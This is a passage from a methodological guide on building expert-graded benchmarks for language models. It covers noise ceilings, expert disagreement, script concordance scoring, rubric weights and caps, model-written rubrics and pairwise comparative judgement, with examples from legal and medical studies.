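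### The noise ceiling

The noise ceiling is the highest score that a perfect system could get, given disagreement among the humans who set the standard. When the score is a correlation, the ceiling is the square root of the reference's reliability. To see why, write the reference mark as quality plus error. A perfect system reports the quality exactly. If the error is unrelated to quality, the covariance between the system's marks and the reference is just the variance of quality, so

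correlation = variance of quality / (SD of quality × SD of reference) = SD of quality / SD of reference = √reliability

where SD is the standard deviation. If one law professor sets the reference, a perfect system can expect a correlation of only √0.58 = 0.76. With three professors the ceiling is √0.81 = 0.90, and with 17 it is 0.98. The ceiling of about 85 that Cooper and colleagues estimate for LMCA reflects the same kind of noise.

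Another expert would score below the ceiling, because that expert's marks also contain errors. One professor's marks would correlate with the average of three others at √(0.58 × 0.81) = 0.68. A system that reaches 0.75 against the same average does better than a typical professor but is still well short of the 0.90 ceiling.

Percentage agreement also has a ceiling. Suppose that experts give pass-or-fail verdicts and each is wrong on a random 10% of answers. Two experts agree 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 82% of the time, and a perfect system agrees with either of them 90% of the time. A system that agreed with one expert 97% of the time must be reproducing many of that expert's mistakes. So 100% agreement is the wrong target, and repeatedly adjusting a model grader to get closer to it can make the grader worse. A more accurate reference raises the ceiling. The majority verdict of three such experts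 is wrong only 2.8% of the time, so a perfect system would agree with it 97.2% of the time.

In *Patient-specific rubric-based evaluation of large language models across longitudinal cancer care* (2026), three clinical experts applied rubrics to 108 language model answers to questions about cancer patients. Pairs of experts agreed on 78%, 78% and 69% of outcomes on three scoring dimensions, and they agreed with the model grader about as often. If the experts' errors are independent, a perfect grader would agree with each expert more often than the experts agree with each other, so this grader could still improve.

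### Separating noise from legitimate disagreement

The square-root formula assumes that every answer has one true quality and that departures from it are errors. If two experts have different but defensible standards, the formula treats that difference as noise.

To check whether a disagreement is noise or a real difference in judgement, the experts can mark the same answers again a few weeks later without seeing their earlier marks. If an expert's own marks change a lot, the disagreement with colleagues is probably mostly noise. If everyone repeats their earlier marks, they either hold different standards or have read the text differently, and their written reasons should show which. The pattern of marks also helps, because errors tend to scatter around one value while two rival views produce two clusters.

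Experts sometimes disagree because of a mistake or a badly written question. *Summative assessment of 5th year medical students' clinical reasoning* describes reviews of exam questions that had divided a panel of medical experts. A few experts had entered the wrong answer by accident, but this wasn't the most common cause. Some questions were ambiguous or faulty, and on others some of the experts were "simply wrong". The examiners had rejected a surprising number of questions that had looked good, and they were still unsure whether those questions were good.

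Many test builders delete the items on which experts disagree. *Evaluation of Situational Judgment Tests in student selection in Indonesia* asked 102 experts and 20 student representatives to judge whether possible responses to a situation were appropriate. It kept an item only if at least 70% of the panel agreed, which removed 176 of 588 items (30%). An admissions test needs an answer key, so the rule makes sense there. Under the same rule, a benchmark of contested questions would lose much of its subject matter, and its raters would appear to agree more than experts in the field do.

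Deleting questions that experts disagree on can also remove informative ones. Fournier and colleagues report that questions with some disagreement on the panel are better than unanimous ones at distinguishing examinees by experience, although very wide disagreement is mostly noise. Their exam format therefore builds the disagreement into the score.

### Scoring against the spread of a panel

A script concordance test measures how a doctor's opinion changes with new information. Each case is uncertain enough that even experts can't give a single solution. In one example from the guide, a doctor suspects a blood clot in an elderly patient's lung and is considering a CT scan. The doctor then learns that the patient once had slightly impaired kidneys, which the scan's contrast agent could damage. The examinee rates how this affects the case for the scan on a five-point scale, from −2 (now strongly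 contraindicated) through 0 (no change) to +2 (strongly indicated).

The panel members take the test individually under the same conditions as the examinees, and their answers become the scoring key. An option's credit is the number of panel members who chose it divided by the number who chose the most popular option. If ten experts give 6, 3, 1 and 0 votes to four options, those options earn 6/6 = 1, 3/6 = 0.5, 1/6 ≈ 0.17 and 0/6 = 0.

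Fournier and colleagues recommend about 15 panel members for a high-stakes exam. Panels of fewer than 10 produce noisier scores, and adding members beyond 20 helps little. An hour-long test with 20 cases and 60 questions usually reaches a reliability above .75.

Scoring 100% on such a test requires always choosing the most popular answer, which is well above expert level. If each of the ten experts in the example is scored against the other nine, the six who chose the most popular option get 1, the three who chose the second most popular get 2/6, and the last gets 0, for an average of 0.70.

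McCoy and colleagues gave language models 750 script concordance questions from ten medical datasets, nine of them previously unreleased. Their preprint, *Do Language Models Think Like Doctors?*, compared four models with 1,070 medical students, 193 residents (doctors in specialist training) and 300 attending physicians. GPT-4o scored highest at 63.6%, followed by Claude 3.5 Sonnet (58.8%), o1-preview (58.5%) and Gemini 1.5 Pro (54.4%). The published version, summarised in PcMED Project's *Do LLMs Reason as Well as Attending Physicians?*, covered ten models. OpenAI's o3 led with 67.8%, while Gemini 2.5 Pro Preview scored 52.1%. Models matched or outperformed students on several exams but didn't reach the level of senior residents or attending physicians.

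Jiang, Ibrahim and Teo (2026) note in *A Rubric Landscape for Evaluating Clinical Reasoning in Large Language Models* that the models also chose −2 and +2 too often and 0 too rarely, which McCoy and colleagues interpreted as overconfidence.

*ER-Reason* (Mehandru, Garg and colleagues, 2025) adapted the format to real emergency-room records, with 787 items from 194 cases. Two physicians rated each item, and a third settled their disagreements. The first two gave exactly the same rating only 52.6% of the time. Models also had to rank the possible diagnoses at the end of each case. The best of eight models, GPT-5.2, had a rank correlation of 0.634 with the physicians' consensus, compared with 0.766 between the two physicians' rankings. Letting a model reason at length before answering didn't help. When the researchers supplied a physician's explanation of how to interpret the latest evidence,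 GPT-5.2's correlation rose to 0.781. The researchers acknowledge that such an explanation may partly give away the answer.

The models in both studies are now old, so their scores are a poor guide to what current systems can do. People also dispute whether the scoring method was fair to the models.

Lineberry, Kreiter and Bordage, in *Threats to validity in the use and interpretation of script concordance test*, reanalysed examinees' answers and found that people could drastically raise their scores by never choosing −2 or +2. Someone who answered 0 to every question would have outscored most of those who used the scale as intended. They concluded that this way of scoring "cannot be recommended".

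Suppose, for example, that five experts choose −1, four choose 0 and one chooses +1. An examinee who chooses −2, realising that the finding counts against the diagnosis but overstating its importance, gets nothing. An examinee who chooses 0, thinking the finding makes no difference, gets 4/5 = 0.8. The language models tended to choose extreme answers and would have lost marks in this way, so some of the gap between models and doctors may come from how they used the scale.

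Defenders of the test have answered some of these criticisms. In *Examining the effects of gaming and guessing on script concordance test scores*, Lubarsky, Dory and colleagues (2018) simulated an examinee who guesses at random on three published tests. The guesser scored two standard deviations below the average real examinee, so the scoring penalises blind guessing. Another defence is that scores rise with experience. In *Construct validity of script concordance testing*, 13 general practitioners averaged 70.4 and 105 students averaged 64.9. This is some evidence that the test measures clinical skill, but the difference is smaller than the standard deviation among the students, and experienced doctors may score higher partly because they use the scale more like the panel does.

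*Assessment methods in medical specialist assessments in the DACH region*, a review of specialist exams in German-speaking countries, reports that the critics propose a three-point scale. In the invented example, −2 and −1 would merge into "less likely" and earn full credit. A builder can rescore existing answers this way to see whether a model's shortfall remains. The builder can also calculate in a few minutes what a system would score by answering 0 to every item. If that score is high, the test needs more items on which the panel clearly favors an answer other than 0.

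The formula gives credit in proportion to votes, whether an answer is a considered minority opinion or a mistake. Some builders therefore remove the items on which experts are more divided. *Assessing decision-making skills with the Script Concordance Test (SCT)* used 15 experts and excluded every item on which their answers didn't cluster around the most common one. The resulting test had a reliability of .85.

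### A minority reading that no model reproduced

When experts hold two defensible views, a model grader could agree with either. *A Two-Phase Stability Study of LLM Judges and Bar Council Examiners* (Akarajaradwong, Lertprasertphakorn and colleagues, 2026) tested this on essays from a mock Thai bar exam. Three trained examiners and 26 language models gave each of the same 15 essays a mark out of 10. They all had the question, the official grading rules and a reference answer.

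The study used Krippendorff's alpha to measure agreement. Alpha resembles kappa but handles numerical marks and any number of raters. It was .36 for the three examiners and .77 for a panel of three leading models. The difference came almost entirely from one question. On the ten answers to the other two, both panels had an alpha of .75.

The trouble was a gap in the grading rules. Three candidates had reached the right conclusion without citing the section of the Thai code that decides the matter. Under the rules, a correct conclusion with unusable reasoning earns 0 to 1, and one with good reasoning earns 7 to 8, but nothing in them covers a missing citation. Examiner A treated the omission as close to fatal, while B and C didn't:

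| Contested answer | Examiner A | Examiner B | Examiner C | Average | Median | Three leading models |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 7 | 8 | 5.3 | 7 | 5.5, 6, 5.5 |
| 2 | 1 | 7 | 7 | 5.0 | 7 | 7, 5.5, 7 |
| 3 | 2 | 6 | 6.5 | 4.8 | 6 | 5.5, 6, 5.5 |

All three models mentioned the missing section in their explanations but penalised it less than examiner A did. Of all 26 models, 22 gave the contested answers an average mark of at least 5, close to the marks from B and C. Three averaged between 3 and 5. Only GPT-5.4 Nano, a small model, came near examiner A, with an average of 2.3, and its marks weren't consistently as low as A's. The models that agreed with the majority came from every company, size and price range in the study.

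The evidence comes from three answers to one question and a single dissenting examiner, so it can't show how often models miss minority views. The confidence interval for the examiners' alpha is also wide, from −.09 to .71. But the case does show that model graders can agree closely even when qualified people disagree.

Akarajaradwong and colleagues point out that the usual way of choosing a model grader makes this worse. Builders tend to pick the model that agrees best with the human panel as a whole, so they would pass over a model that shared examiner A's view. One remedy is to choose the grader using only the items the panel agrees on, and to report its behaviour on the split items separately.

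### Combining the ratings

The Thai marks also show how much the standard depends on the method of combining ratings. A majority vote on the first contested answer puts it in the "good reasoning" band and discards A's opinion. Voting works well against random slips but badly when it removes a view that a third of the profession holds.

Averaging gives the same answer 5.3, which falls in the grading rules' 5 to 6 band for acceptable reasoning, though none of the three examiners had put it there. Averaging works better when marks scatter around one value, and it makes full use of a numerical scale. But one consistently harsh rater lowers every average. Harshness matters less if raters only choose the better of two answers. Nagl cites a study in which such pairwise comparisons recovered the intended order of legal answers better than rubric scores did.

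Discussion, unlike voting or averaging, can uncover a sentence that someone overlooked. It can also fill a gap in the rules. The Thai examiners could have met, agreed on how many marks to deduct for a missing citation, and marked the answers again. The builder should publish such an agreement as a new rule, because another panel might have chosen differently. Akarajaradwong and colleagues deliberately skipped calibration beforehand, since it would have hidden the disagreement they wanted to study. A senior or stubborn member can also sway the consensus, so it's worth checking whether the final marks are repeatedly close to the same person's first marks.

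The remaining approach is to keep the whole distribution of opinions. Script concordance scoring does this only partly, because a system still has to choose one answer and does best by choosing the most popular. A builder could instead ask the system to forecast what share of experts would choose each answer, and score the forecast against a randomly chosen expert's vote with the Brier rule, which sums the squared errors over all the answers, so lower scores are better. If ten experts split 6, 3 and 1 over three answers, a forecast of 60%, 30% and 10% has an expected score of 0.54, while a forecast of 100% for the most popular answer has an expected score of 0.80. This method rewards knowing that the question is contested, but it measures how well a system predicts experts, which isn't the same as judging well.

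Estimating a distribution of expert views also requires a larger panel. If 30% of a profession holds a view, the share of a ten-person panel that holds it has a standard error of about 14 percentage points. A panel of three, like the one in the Thai study, can show that a minority view exists but not how common it is.

A mix of averaging and discussion is practical for most benchmarks. The builder can average small differences between ratings and ask the experts to discuss large ones. If the experts still disagree after discussion and each side can defend its reading, the item should record both readings so that a grader can credit a well-argued answer on either side. Publishing every individual rating, with the first ratings separate from the revised ones, lets other people combine them differently and see whether the ranking of systems changes.

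## Writing a rubric that credits good answers and catches bad ones

Once experts have agreed on a standard, or recorded two defensible versions of it, someone has to turn it into a rubric that other graders can apply. Suppose an item gives the clause from *Tillman v Egon Zehnder* and asks whether the employer can enforce it. A first draft of the rubric might look like this:

| | Criterion | Points |
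|---|---|---|
| 1 | Explains that being "interested" in a business includes owning shares in it | 2 |
| 2 | Asks whether a court could delete "or interested" without rewriting the rest | 2 |
| 3 | Weighs whether the deletion would cause a major change in the overall effect of the restraints | 3 |
| 4 | Concludes that the employer can enforce the rest | 3 |
| 5 | Relies on a case that doesn't exist | −4 |

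An expert could object to several of these criteria. Criterion 4 gives credit for a verdict, whatever the reasons for it. An answer whose main authority is made up still gets 6 out of 10 if it meets every other criterion.

### Listing what a good answer must do

Some criteria come from the wording of the question. Others come from what a well-informed reader would expect without asking, and from mistakes that people or models tend to make. In *ResearchRubrics* (2025), Sharma, Zhang and colleagues wrote 2,593 criteria for 101 questions of the kind people give to "deep research" agents, which search the web and write long reports. An unstated requirement might be that an explanation of a medical treatment should mention side effects. In the systems they tested, 45–50% of all failures came from missing unstated requirements or failing to connect information from different sources, and a rubric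 that only restated the question would have missed many of these failures.

Rubric writers can work from the question or from an ideal answer. In *RubricBench* (Zhang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026), annotators wrote criteria from the question alone so that no answer could influence them. *A Rubric-Based Controlled Comparison of Frontier Language Models* (Ismail, Chen and Merali, 2026) started from ideal answers written by clinicians. An ideal answer helps a rubric writer notice steps that are easy to forget, but it ties the criteria to one person's approach. It's safer to list criteria from the question first, then check the list against an ideal answer and mark any criterion that only the ideal answer suggested.

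A grader should be able to apply each criterion on its own. *Rubricon* (Tkachenko, Goh et al., 2026) recommends that a criterion test one requirement, state what counts as a pass, contain all the information the grader needs, and not refer to other criteria. "Cites the leading case and applies it correctly" breaks two of these rules, because it sets two requirements and doesn't name the case. Nagl, however, cites studies in which splitting criteria further didn't help, and suggests one step for each thing the expert expects, with a few yes-or-no requirements per step.

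### General or task-specific criteria

Evidence from law suggests that saving time by using the same criteria for every item, such as accuracy, reasoning and clarity, works badly unless the grader also has something specific to the task. Nagl describes a study in which language models graded German criminal-law solutions without a rubric or sample solution, and their marks barely correlated with human graders' marks.

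In another study, GPT-5 graded German exam scripts. The points scheme raised its agreement with human graders more than the sample solution did, and agreement was highest when it had both. Weighted kappa rose from .31 to .60 in criminal law and from .58 to .91 in public law. But the study used only 87 scripts, and GPT-5.1 agreed less with the human graders when given the same material.

General criteria can work when a reference answer supplies the specifics. The model grader in BenGER, the benchmark of German case solutions, used ten general criteria and a reference solution, and its marks correlated at .76 with the average of three human reviewers' marks. Specifics also help human graders agree. In a German mock exam, the spread between graders' marks was 5.25 points without a points scheme and 2.94 with one.

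### Credit for conclusions or for reasoning

Criterion 4 in the draft gives three points to an answer that reaches the right outcome for the reason the Supreme Court rejected. An answer that weighs everything carefully but reaches the opposite conclusion loses three points. Nagl recommends giving credit for the argument. The criterion could be changed to "Reaches a conclusion that follows from its own findings on deletion and overall effect" and be worth one point, with the other two points moved to criterion 3.

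Final results should still earn points where experts agree on what is correct. OpenAI's *FrontierScience* benchmark (Wang, Lin and colleagues, 2026) gives credit for both the final answer and the steps towards it. The published research set has 60 questions in physics, chemistry and biology, each meant to take a scientist at least three to five hours. Every question has a 10-point rubric, and an answer with 7 or more points counts as a success. In January 2026, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5 shared the highest success rate, at 25%.

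A pass mark of this kind can rank models misleadingly. A model that scored 6 on every question would have a success rate of 0%, while one that scored 7 on a quarter of the questions and 0 on the rest would have a success rate of 25%. Reporting the average score alongside the success rate avoids this problem and requires no extra grading.

### Yes or no, or a finer scale

Sharma and colleagues had model graders label each criterion satisfied (1), partially satisfied (0.5) or not satisfied (0). They then rescored the answers, counting partial success as failure. The best system, Google's Gemini Deep Research, scored 67.7% with partial credit and 61.5% without it. OpenAI's system fell from 66.4% to 59.7% and Perplexity's from 56.6% to 48.7%, so the order stayed the same.

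The model graders agreed with human experts much better when grading on two levels rather than three, with a macro F1 of 0.72 to 0.76 against 0.53 to 0.57. Macro F1 is the average over the verdicts of a score that combines how often the grader is right when it gives a verdict with how often it gives that verdict when the humans did. Part of the gap arises because random guessing scores about 0.5 with two equally common verdicts and about 0.33 with three. Nagl adds that coarse labels raise agreement partly by discarding information.

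Where a half point is useful, the rubric's author can define what earns it. A sample rubric in *FrontierScience* does this for a question about making a family of pigment molecules. An answer gets a full point for explaining that the traditional method gives chemists little control over particular positions in the molecule, half a point for mentioning the method's limits without that detail, and no points otherwise. The author can also split the degrees of credit into two yes-or-no criteria. Sharma and colleagues found that adding short examples to criteria raised agreement on two-level grades by one to three points.

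Even a yes-or-no criterion needs more than two possible results. Nagl would record "not met" separately from "not applicable", "the grader is uncertain" and "the check failed for technical reasons". If a program stores all four as zero, nobody can later tell whether a zero means a bad answer or a failed check.

### Weights and penalties

The usual score is a weighted sum, divided by the most that an answer could earn:

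score = sum of (weight × verdict) / sum of the positive weights

Suppose an answer meets criteria 1 and 2 in the draft, partly meets criterion 3, fails criterion 4 and invents a case. Its score is (2 + 2 + 1.5 − 4) / 10 = 0.15.

Sharma and colleagues used weights from −5 to 5. Criteria weighted 4 or 5 are those an answer must meet to be adequate, and lower positive weights mark desirable extras. Because the weights are added, meeting five criteria worth one point each can make up for missing one worth five. A rubric writer can check whether this trade-off is right by describing two imaginary answers to an expert, one that meets only the five-point criterion and one that meets only the five one-point criteria. If the expert clearly prefers one, the weights need to change.

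Weights also stop working when nearly every criterion is essential. Ismail and colleagues wrote 184 criteria for five difficult clinical cases and weighted them from 1 (trivial) to 5 (critical). Three leading models from early 2026 passed 80–90% of the trivial criteria but only 32–42% of the critical ones. This gap is worrying, but 108 of the 184 criteria had the highest weight and only 11 had a weight of 1 or 2. In one case, about a pregnant woman with pre-eclampsia and asthma, 38 of the 42 criteria were critical. That case supplied 33 of the 55 critical criteria that all three models failed. A model that fails one criterion tends to fail others that depend on the same treatment decision, so one disagreement with the ideal answer can look like dozens of separate mistakes.

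A rubric should also limit the points it gives for style. Nagl cites a proposal to reserve 15–25% of the points in German exams for structure, method and language. If graders can award those points on overall impression, they will again disagree in the way the rubric was meant to prevent. Nagl prefers to attach the points to particular steps, but would also accept a small general component, perhaps a tenth of the total, that a grader can award only with a written reason. This component would let graders reward a sound approach that nobody foresaw.

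Penalties work best when they describe an error, so that "yes" always means the error is present. Penalties for false or irrelevant material also discourage padding, because added text can then lose points. In the ResearchRubrics tests, longer reports from two of the three systems tended to score higher, with correlations of about 0.24 to 0.28. Sharma and colleagues couldn't tell whether this was because longer reports contain more of what the criteria reward or because of a bias towards length.

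### A good answer that takes another route

Defensible alternatives are hard to score when a rubric follows one reference answer. Suppose a builder wrote the Tillman item in early 2017, before any court had ruled. Step A of the reference answer, worth 4 points, is to conclude that "interested" covers shareholdings. Step B, worth 6 points, is to determine whether a court can cut the words. Another answer makes a careful case that the word doesn't cover shareholdings, which is what the High Court judge was about to decide. On that view the clause isn't too wide, so there is nothing to cut and step B never arises.

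Nagl works through an abstract case with these same points. The obvious totals are 10, for all the steps in the reference, and 4, for the steps that this answer needed. Neither is fair:

| Answer | Total of 10 | Total of the steps needed |
|---|---|---|
| Does A and B perfectly | 10/10 = 100% | 10/10 = 100% |
| Does A perfectly and fails B | 4/10 = 40% | 4/10 = 40% |
| Argues A the other way perfectly, so B doesn't arise | 4/10 = 40% | 4/4 = 100% |

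If the total is 10, the sound short answer gets the same mark as one that failed the harder half of the question. If the total is 4, it gets full marks for less work, so a system that always gave the short answer would beat one that attempted both steps and made a small mistake in the second.

The experts have to decide how much credit the short route should get, because it can't be calculated. They can give that route its own criteria, such as answering the best argument for the wider reading, and weight them until they consider the two routes equally demanding. Nagl's principle is that paths should have equal weight for equal performance, not for equal length.

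The builder can also change the question by adding "If you think the clause is valid as it stands, say what a court should do if it disagreed." In German exams, this is called an auxiliary opinion. Everyone then has to do step B, so a total of 10 is fair. But the extra sentence hints at a problem with the clause, so the item no longer tests whether a system would have noticed the problem without help.

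In either case, the grader has to record why a step is missing. If the answer rejected A on defensible grounds, B is not applicable. If it rejected A wrongly, the missing step is a follow-on error, and the grader shouldn't deduct the same points again. An answer that contradicts itself shouldn't be graded on whichever route scores higher. When an answer takes a route that the rubric doesn't cover, an expert should review it. As of October 2026, Nagl had found no automatic grader of legal answers that had been tested with alternative routes, so builders shouldn't assume that a model grader will handle them well.

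### A fatal error among many small points

Rubrics can also be too generous. *LLM-as-a-Judge is Bad* (Karp, Kubaszewska and colleagues, 2025) tested three language models on the exam for Poland's National Appeal Chamber, which decides disputes over public contracts. The written part gives candidates the facts of a case and two hours to write a judgment. The official committee marked the models' judgments, and so did GPT-4o, a model from 2024.

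GPT-4o graded the three judgments on eight criteria taken from the committee's documents. Legal provisions and factual analysis were worth 30 points each, the construction of the judgment 20, and the wording of the ruling 10. Legal language, vocabulary, clarity and general style were worth 10 together. Nagl reports that GPT-4o gave the judgments 85 to 90 points out of 100, even though it had the correct legal analysis. The committee gave them 8 to 37 and failed all three for cardinal errors, which are serious enough to fail an answer by themselves.

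Adding up the points was part of the problem, because an answer that lost every point for legal provisions could still score 70. But the weights don't explain the whole gap. A grader that awards 85 points has deducted only 15, so GPT-4o must have given each judgment at least 45 of the 60 points for law and facts. It either missed the errors or treated them as minor. Three judgments and one old grader aren't enough to show how often this happens, but they do show that it can happen without any sign in the rubric scores.

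An ordinary penalty is usually too small to help. If a rubric's positive weights add up to 80, a penalty of 5 lowers the score by about 6 percentage points. A cap is stronger:

final score = the smaller of the weighted sum and the cap

If the Tillman rubric capped answers that rely on an invented case at 3 points, the answer that would otherwise have scored 6 would score 3. Alternatively, a benchmark can leave the score unchanged and separately report how many of a system's answers contained a fatal error, since people deciding whether to use the system often want to know that.

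Nagl notes that examiners disagree about which errors should be fatal, so the panel should agree on a short list before grading starts. The list should describe each error concretely, because a cap has no effect if the grader doesn't recognise the error. Nobody tested whether such a rule would have caught the mistakes in the Polish judgments. A person should confirm each cap, because one applied by mistake can ruin a good answer's score.

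It also helps to have a program apply the cap. Zhang and colleagues found that even with a correct human-written rubric, model graders let lesser qualities outweigh essential requirements. One rubric required a complete piece of replacement code. The grader identified an answer as failing this requirement but still chose it because it explained the problem better.

*ExecRubrics* (Dhole, Clarke and Agichtein, 2026) turns the whole rubric into a program, because a weighted sum treats criteria as independent and so can't express prerequisites, alternatives or overrides. For example, if a patient mentions a penicillin allergy, the program can switch to checks that reward other antibiotics and penalise recommending amoxicillin, a type of penicillin, without a warning.

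Researchers had language models write programs that score answers, then tested how often each program gave the better of two answers the higher score. The best programs were right 91% of the time on a dataset of arguments and 75% on general requests, but only 53% on health questions, close to the 50% expected from guessing. GPT-5.5, choosing without a rubric, was right 90%, 79% and 64% of the time, respectively. The programs ran up to 192 times faster than a model grader, but they can miss a valid answer that uses unexpected wording, and a system could learn to trigger their checks without giving better answers. One program listed a maximum score of 20 points when its parts added up to 19.

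The experiment doesn't show how much overrides help, because the programs differed from ordinary rubrics in other ways. Builders can adopt the low-risk part of the idea by having a person or a model judge each criterion, then using a short program to apply the prerequisites and caps and add up the points. Nagl also recommends leaving the addition to code, because language models make mistakes when adding.

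### Review, trial and a fixed version

A second expert should review the rubric before anyone uses it. In Ismail and colleagues' study, a second clinician checked whether each criterion was medically defensible, whether the weights made sense and whether anything was missing. Every *FrontierScience* research question had at least two independent reviews, and if the writer and a reviewer couldn't agree, the team dropped the question. Sharma and colleagues used three "experts" per question, who had strong technical backgrounds but weren't necessarily specialists in its subject. A rubric for legal or medical advice needs a specialist. The reviewer can test the rubric by sketching a good answer that it would mark down and a bad one that it would reward.

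The next step is to grade perhaps ten real answers of varying quality and compare their order by score with an expert's overall ranking. If an answer the expert likes scores badly, the rubric may have missed a defensible approach or given too much weight to something minor. If a poor answer scores well, a criterion or a cap is probably missing. The author can usually cut criteria that every answer passes, except those for rare but dangerous errors, which may not appear in a sample of ten.

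The answers should come from several systems. Wang and colleagues discarded or rewrote questions on which OpenAI's models did well, and they expect this to bias the finished benchmark against those models. Ismail and colleagues kept only cases on which the three models averaged less than 0.60, so the models' low overall scores partly reflect this selection.

After the trial, the author gives the rubric a version number and stops changing that version. When graders find faults later, Nagl's rule is to correct them in a new version, record the changes, and regrade every earlier answer on the criteria that changed. Otherwise two systems may have different scores only because the rubric changed between their tests.

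### Letting a model write the rubric

Good rubrics take a long time to write. ResearchRubrics took more than 2,800 hours of human work, or about 28 per question. Nagl cites a Chinese legal benchmark that needed about three expert hours per item, which is still a lot for hundreds of items. A language model can draft a rubric in seconds, but these drafts have been much worse than human rubrics.

Zhang and colleagues measured the difference with 1,147 pairs of answers for which people had already chosen the better one. They gave model graders no rubric, a rubric that the grader wrote itself, or a human one, and counted how often the grader chose the same answer as the people:

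| Model grader | No rubric | Its own rubric | Human rubric |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-v3.2 | 38.8% | 57.8% | 84.9% |
| GPT-5.1 | 51.5% | 54.6% | 82.9% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 57.3% | 60.4% | 82.5% |

Guessing would be right 50% of the time. Without a rubric, some graders did worse than that because the researchers had selected difficult pairs, including many in which the worse answer was longer, better formatted or more confident. The gap of 22 to 28 points between the last two columns therefore applies to difficult pairs and is probably smaller on ordinary ones.

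Extra compute didn't help Gemini 3 Flash, which stayed at about 57% whether it used 4 or 32 of its own rubrics. It reached 75% with just two criteria from a human rubric. Five methods of generating rubrics recovered 26% to 54% of the human criteria, and 54% to 76% of the criteria they produced matched no human criterion. Some of those criteria may have been reasonable points that the annotators left out.

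The model-written rubrics often took the question's assumptions for granted. One user asked what the savings would be on "120000 for 30 year" without giving an interest rate. The human rubric required the answer to ask for the missing rate. The model's rubric checked the arithmetic, so it favoured an answer that made up a rate of 3%. Another user wanted code that would translate every possible database query from one language to another. The human rubric gave credit for saying that this was unrealistic, while the model's rubric listed programming tools that the code should use.

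Tkachenko and colleagues have since narrowed the gap somewhat by testing draft criteria on real answers. Their method, Rubricon, collects answers from a strong and a weak model and has a language model write five draft rubrics. It then applies the discrimination index to criteria, keeping the draft whose criteria the strong model passes most often relative to the weak one. Next it looks for missing criteria, partly by having a model write deliberately bad answers that the draft might not catch. A separate reviewer lists the defects in those answers, and these become new criteria. Finally, Rubricon removes criteria that the weak model passes clearly more often than the strong one, or that an evasive answer could meet.

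The Rubricon evaluation used each method's rubrics to rank answers from eight models and compared the rankings with those from expert rubrics. Averaged over four benchmarks, the rank correlation was 0.359 for a single draft, 0.393 for the best competing method and 0.428 for Rubricon after two rounds. On the RubricBench pairs, excluding those with nearly equal scores, Rubricon agreed with people 59.8% of the time. That exclusion means the figure isn't directly comparable with the table, but it gives no sign that the gap to human rubrics has closed. GPT-5.1 wrote the rubrics, and newer models may do better.

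The pruning step could also delete a criterion that catches a mistake typical of strong models, because the weak model would pass it more often and the criterion would look misaligned. Human authors can use the method's deliberately bad answers and its comparison of pass rates, but they should read each criterion before deleting it.

Tkachenko and colleagues recommend that experts always review and improve the generated rubrics. To make the review easier, Nagl suggests that a model-written draft label each criterion by its origin. Reviewers can then skim criteria that restate the question or the expert's notes, and spend most of their time on the alternatives, weights and assumptions that the model added. After the review, a model shouldn't expand the experts' wording to clarify it. When Sharma and colleagues had a model add qualifications and examples to human criteria, the model graders'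 agreement with people on yes-or-no verdicts fell from 0.72–0.76 to 0.51–0.56.

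## Comparing answers in pairs

In comparative judgement, a grader reads two answers to the same question and chooses the better one, and a statistical model combines many such choices into a ranking. Unlike a rubric, this method doesn't require anyone to say in advance what a good answer contains.

The psychologist Louis Thurstone set out the theory in 1927. He assumed that people's impressions of a thing vary from one occasion to the next, and that they choose whichever of two things impresses them more at the time. Nearly every grader will choose the same essay if two differ greatly in quality, but the closer the essays are, the more evenly the choices will split. Disagreement that would make marks less reliable therefore helps to measure how much the answers differ in quality. Examiners have since used the method for language tests, essays and design projects, as Egelandsdal and Færstad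 describe in *Beyond reliability* (2026).

### From choices to a ranking

The usual way to combine the choices is the Bradley–Terry model, which the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. It gives each answer a positive number called its strength. If answers A and B have strengths a and b, then

P(A beats B) = a / (a + b)

An answer three times as strong as its rival should therefore win three quarters of the time.

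Suppose that 15 lawyers compare three answers to the question about the Tillman clause. Answer A finds the clause too wide and asks whether a court can cut the offending words. B finds it too wide and stops there. C says that "interested" doesn't cover shareholdings. Each lawyer judges all three pairs:

| Pair | Lawyers' choices | Model's prediction |
|---|---|---|
| A and B | 9 to 6 | 10 to 5 |
| A and C | 13 to 2 | 12 to 3 |
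| B and C | 9 to 6 | 10 to 5 |

A wins 22 times, B 15 times and C 8 times. The best-fitting strengths are the ones that predict exactly these totals, and a computer finds them by repeated adjustment. Here they are 4 for A, 2 for B and 1 for C, which ranks the three in that order. A should then win 4/6 of its 15 comparisons with B (10) and 4/5 of its 15 with C (12), for a total of 22.

Only the ratios matter, so strengths of 40, 20 and 10 would mean the same thing. Researchers often publish the logarithms instead, which turn equal ratios into equal gaps. In this example they are 0.69, 0 and −0.69 when centred on zero.

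Counting wins would have given the same order, because every answer faced the same opponents equally often. The model is more useful when answers face different opponents, since ten wins over strong answers are better evidence of strength than ten wins over weak ones. It can also estimate how two answers would compare when nobody has compared them directly, as long as a chain of other comparisons connects them. An answer that wins every comparison has no finite best-fitting strength, so the software has to pull extreme estimates towards the middle.

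The model assumes that the answers lie on a single scale. If six of ten experts always prefer A and the other four always prefer B, it gives A 1.5 times the strength of B. It would give the same result if all ten experts were unsure and each chose A 60% of the time. The builder should therefore record who made each choice, and can then use repeat judgements to tell the two cases apart, as with marks.

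### Setting up the comparisons

As with marking, graders shouldn't know who or what wrote each answer. Unless the test also measures layout, the builder should put all the answers into the same format, which helps to hide this. The builder should also randomise which answer appears first, in case graders favour one position. The order of the pairs should be random too, so that graders don't always judge the same systems when they're tired.

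Another decision is whether to allow ties. Forcing graders to choose between two equal answers does no harm, because they will pick each one about half the time and the model will rate the two as equal. Graders may still dislike having to choose. Some examiners in Egelandsdal and Færstad's study were uncomfortable choosing between papers with different but comparable strengths.

Graders don't need to compare every possible pair, which for a hundred answers would mean 4,950 comparisons. Egelandsdal and Færstad cite a meta-analysis of scale separation reliability, which estimates how much of the spread in the fitted strengths reflects real differences between answers. Reaching .70 took 10 to 14 comparisons per answer, and reaching .90 took 25 to 37. Since each comparison involves two answers, a hundred answers would need 600 comparisons at 12 per answer, or 1,500 at 30 per answer.

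Adaptive software tries to save effort by pairing answers that seem close in quality, because choosing between them provides the most information. However, this can inflate the reliability estimate and hide disagreement between examiners. Random pairing is less efficient but makes the estimate easier to trust.

If there are few comparisons, the builder can skip fitting a Bradley–Terry model. *How to Build a Benchmark That Actually Measures Taste* (2026) uses the experts' majority vote on each pair as the standard. It fits the model only for rankings and additional analysis, and only if each item has been compared with at least three others on average.

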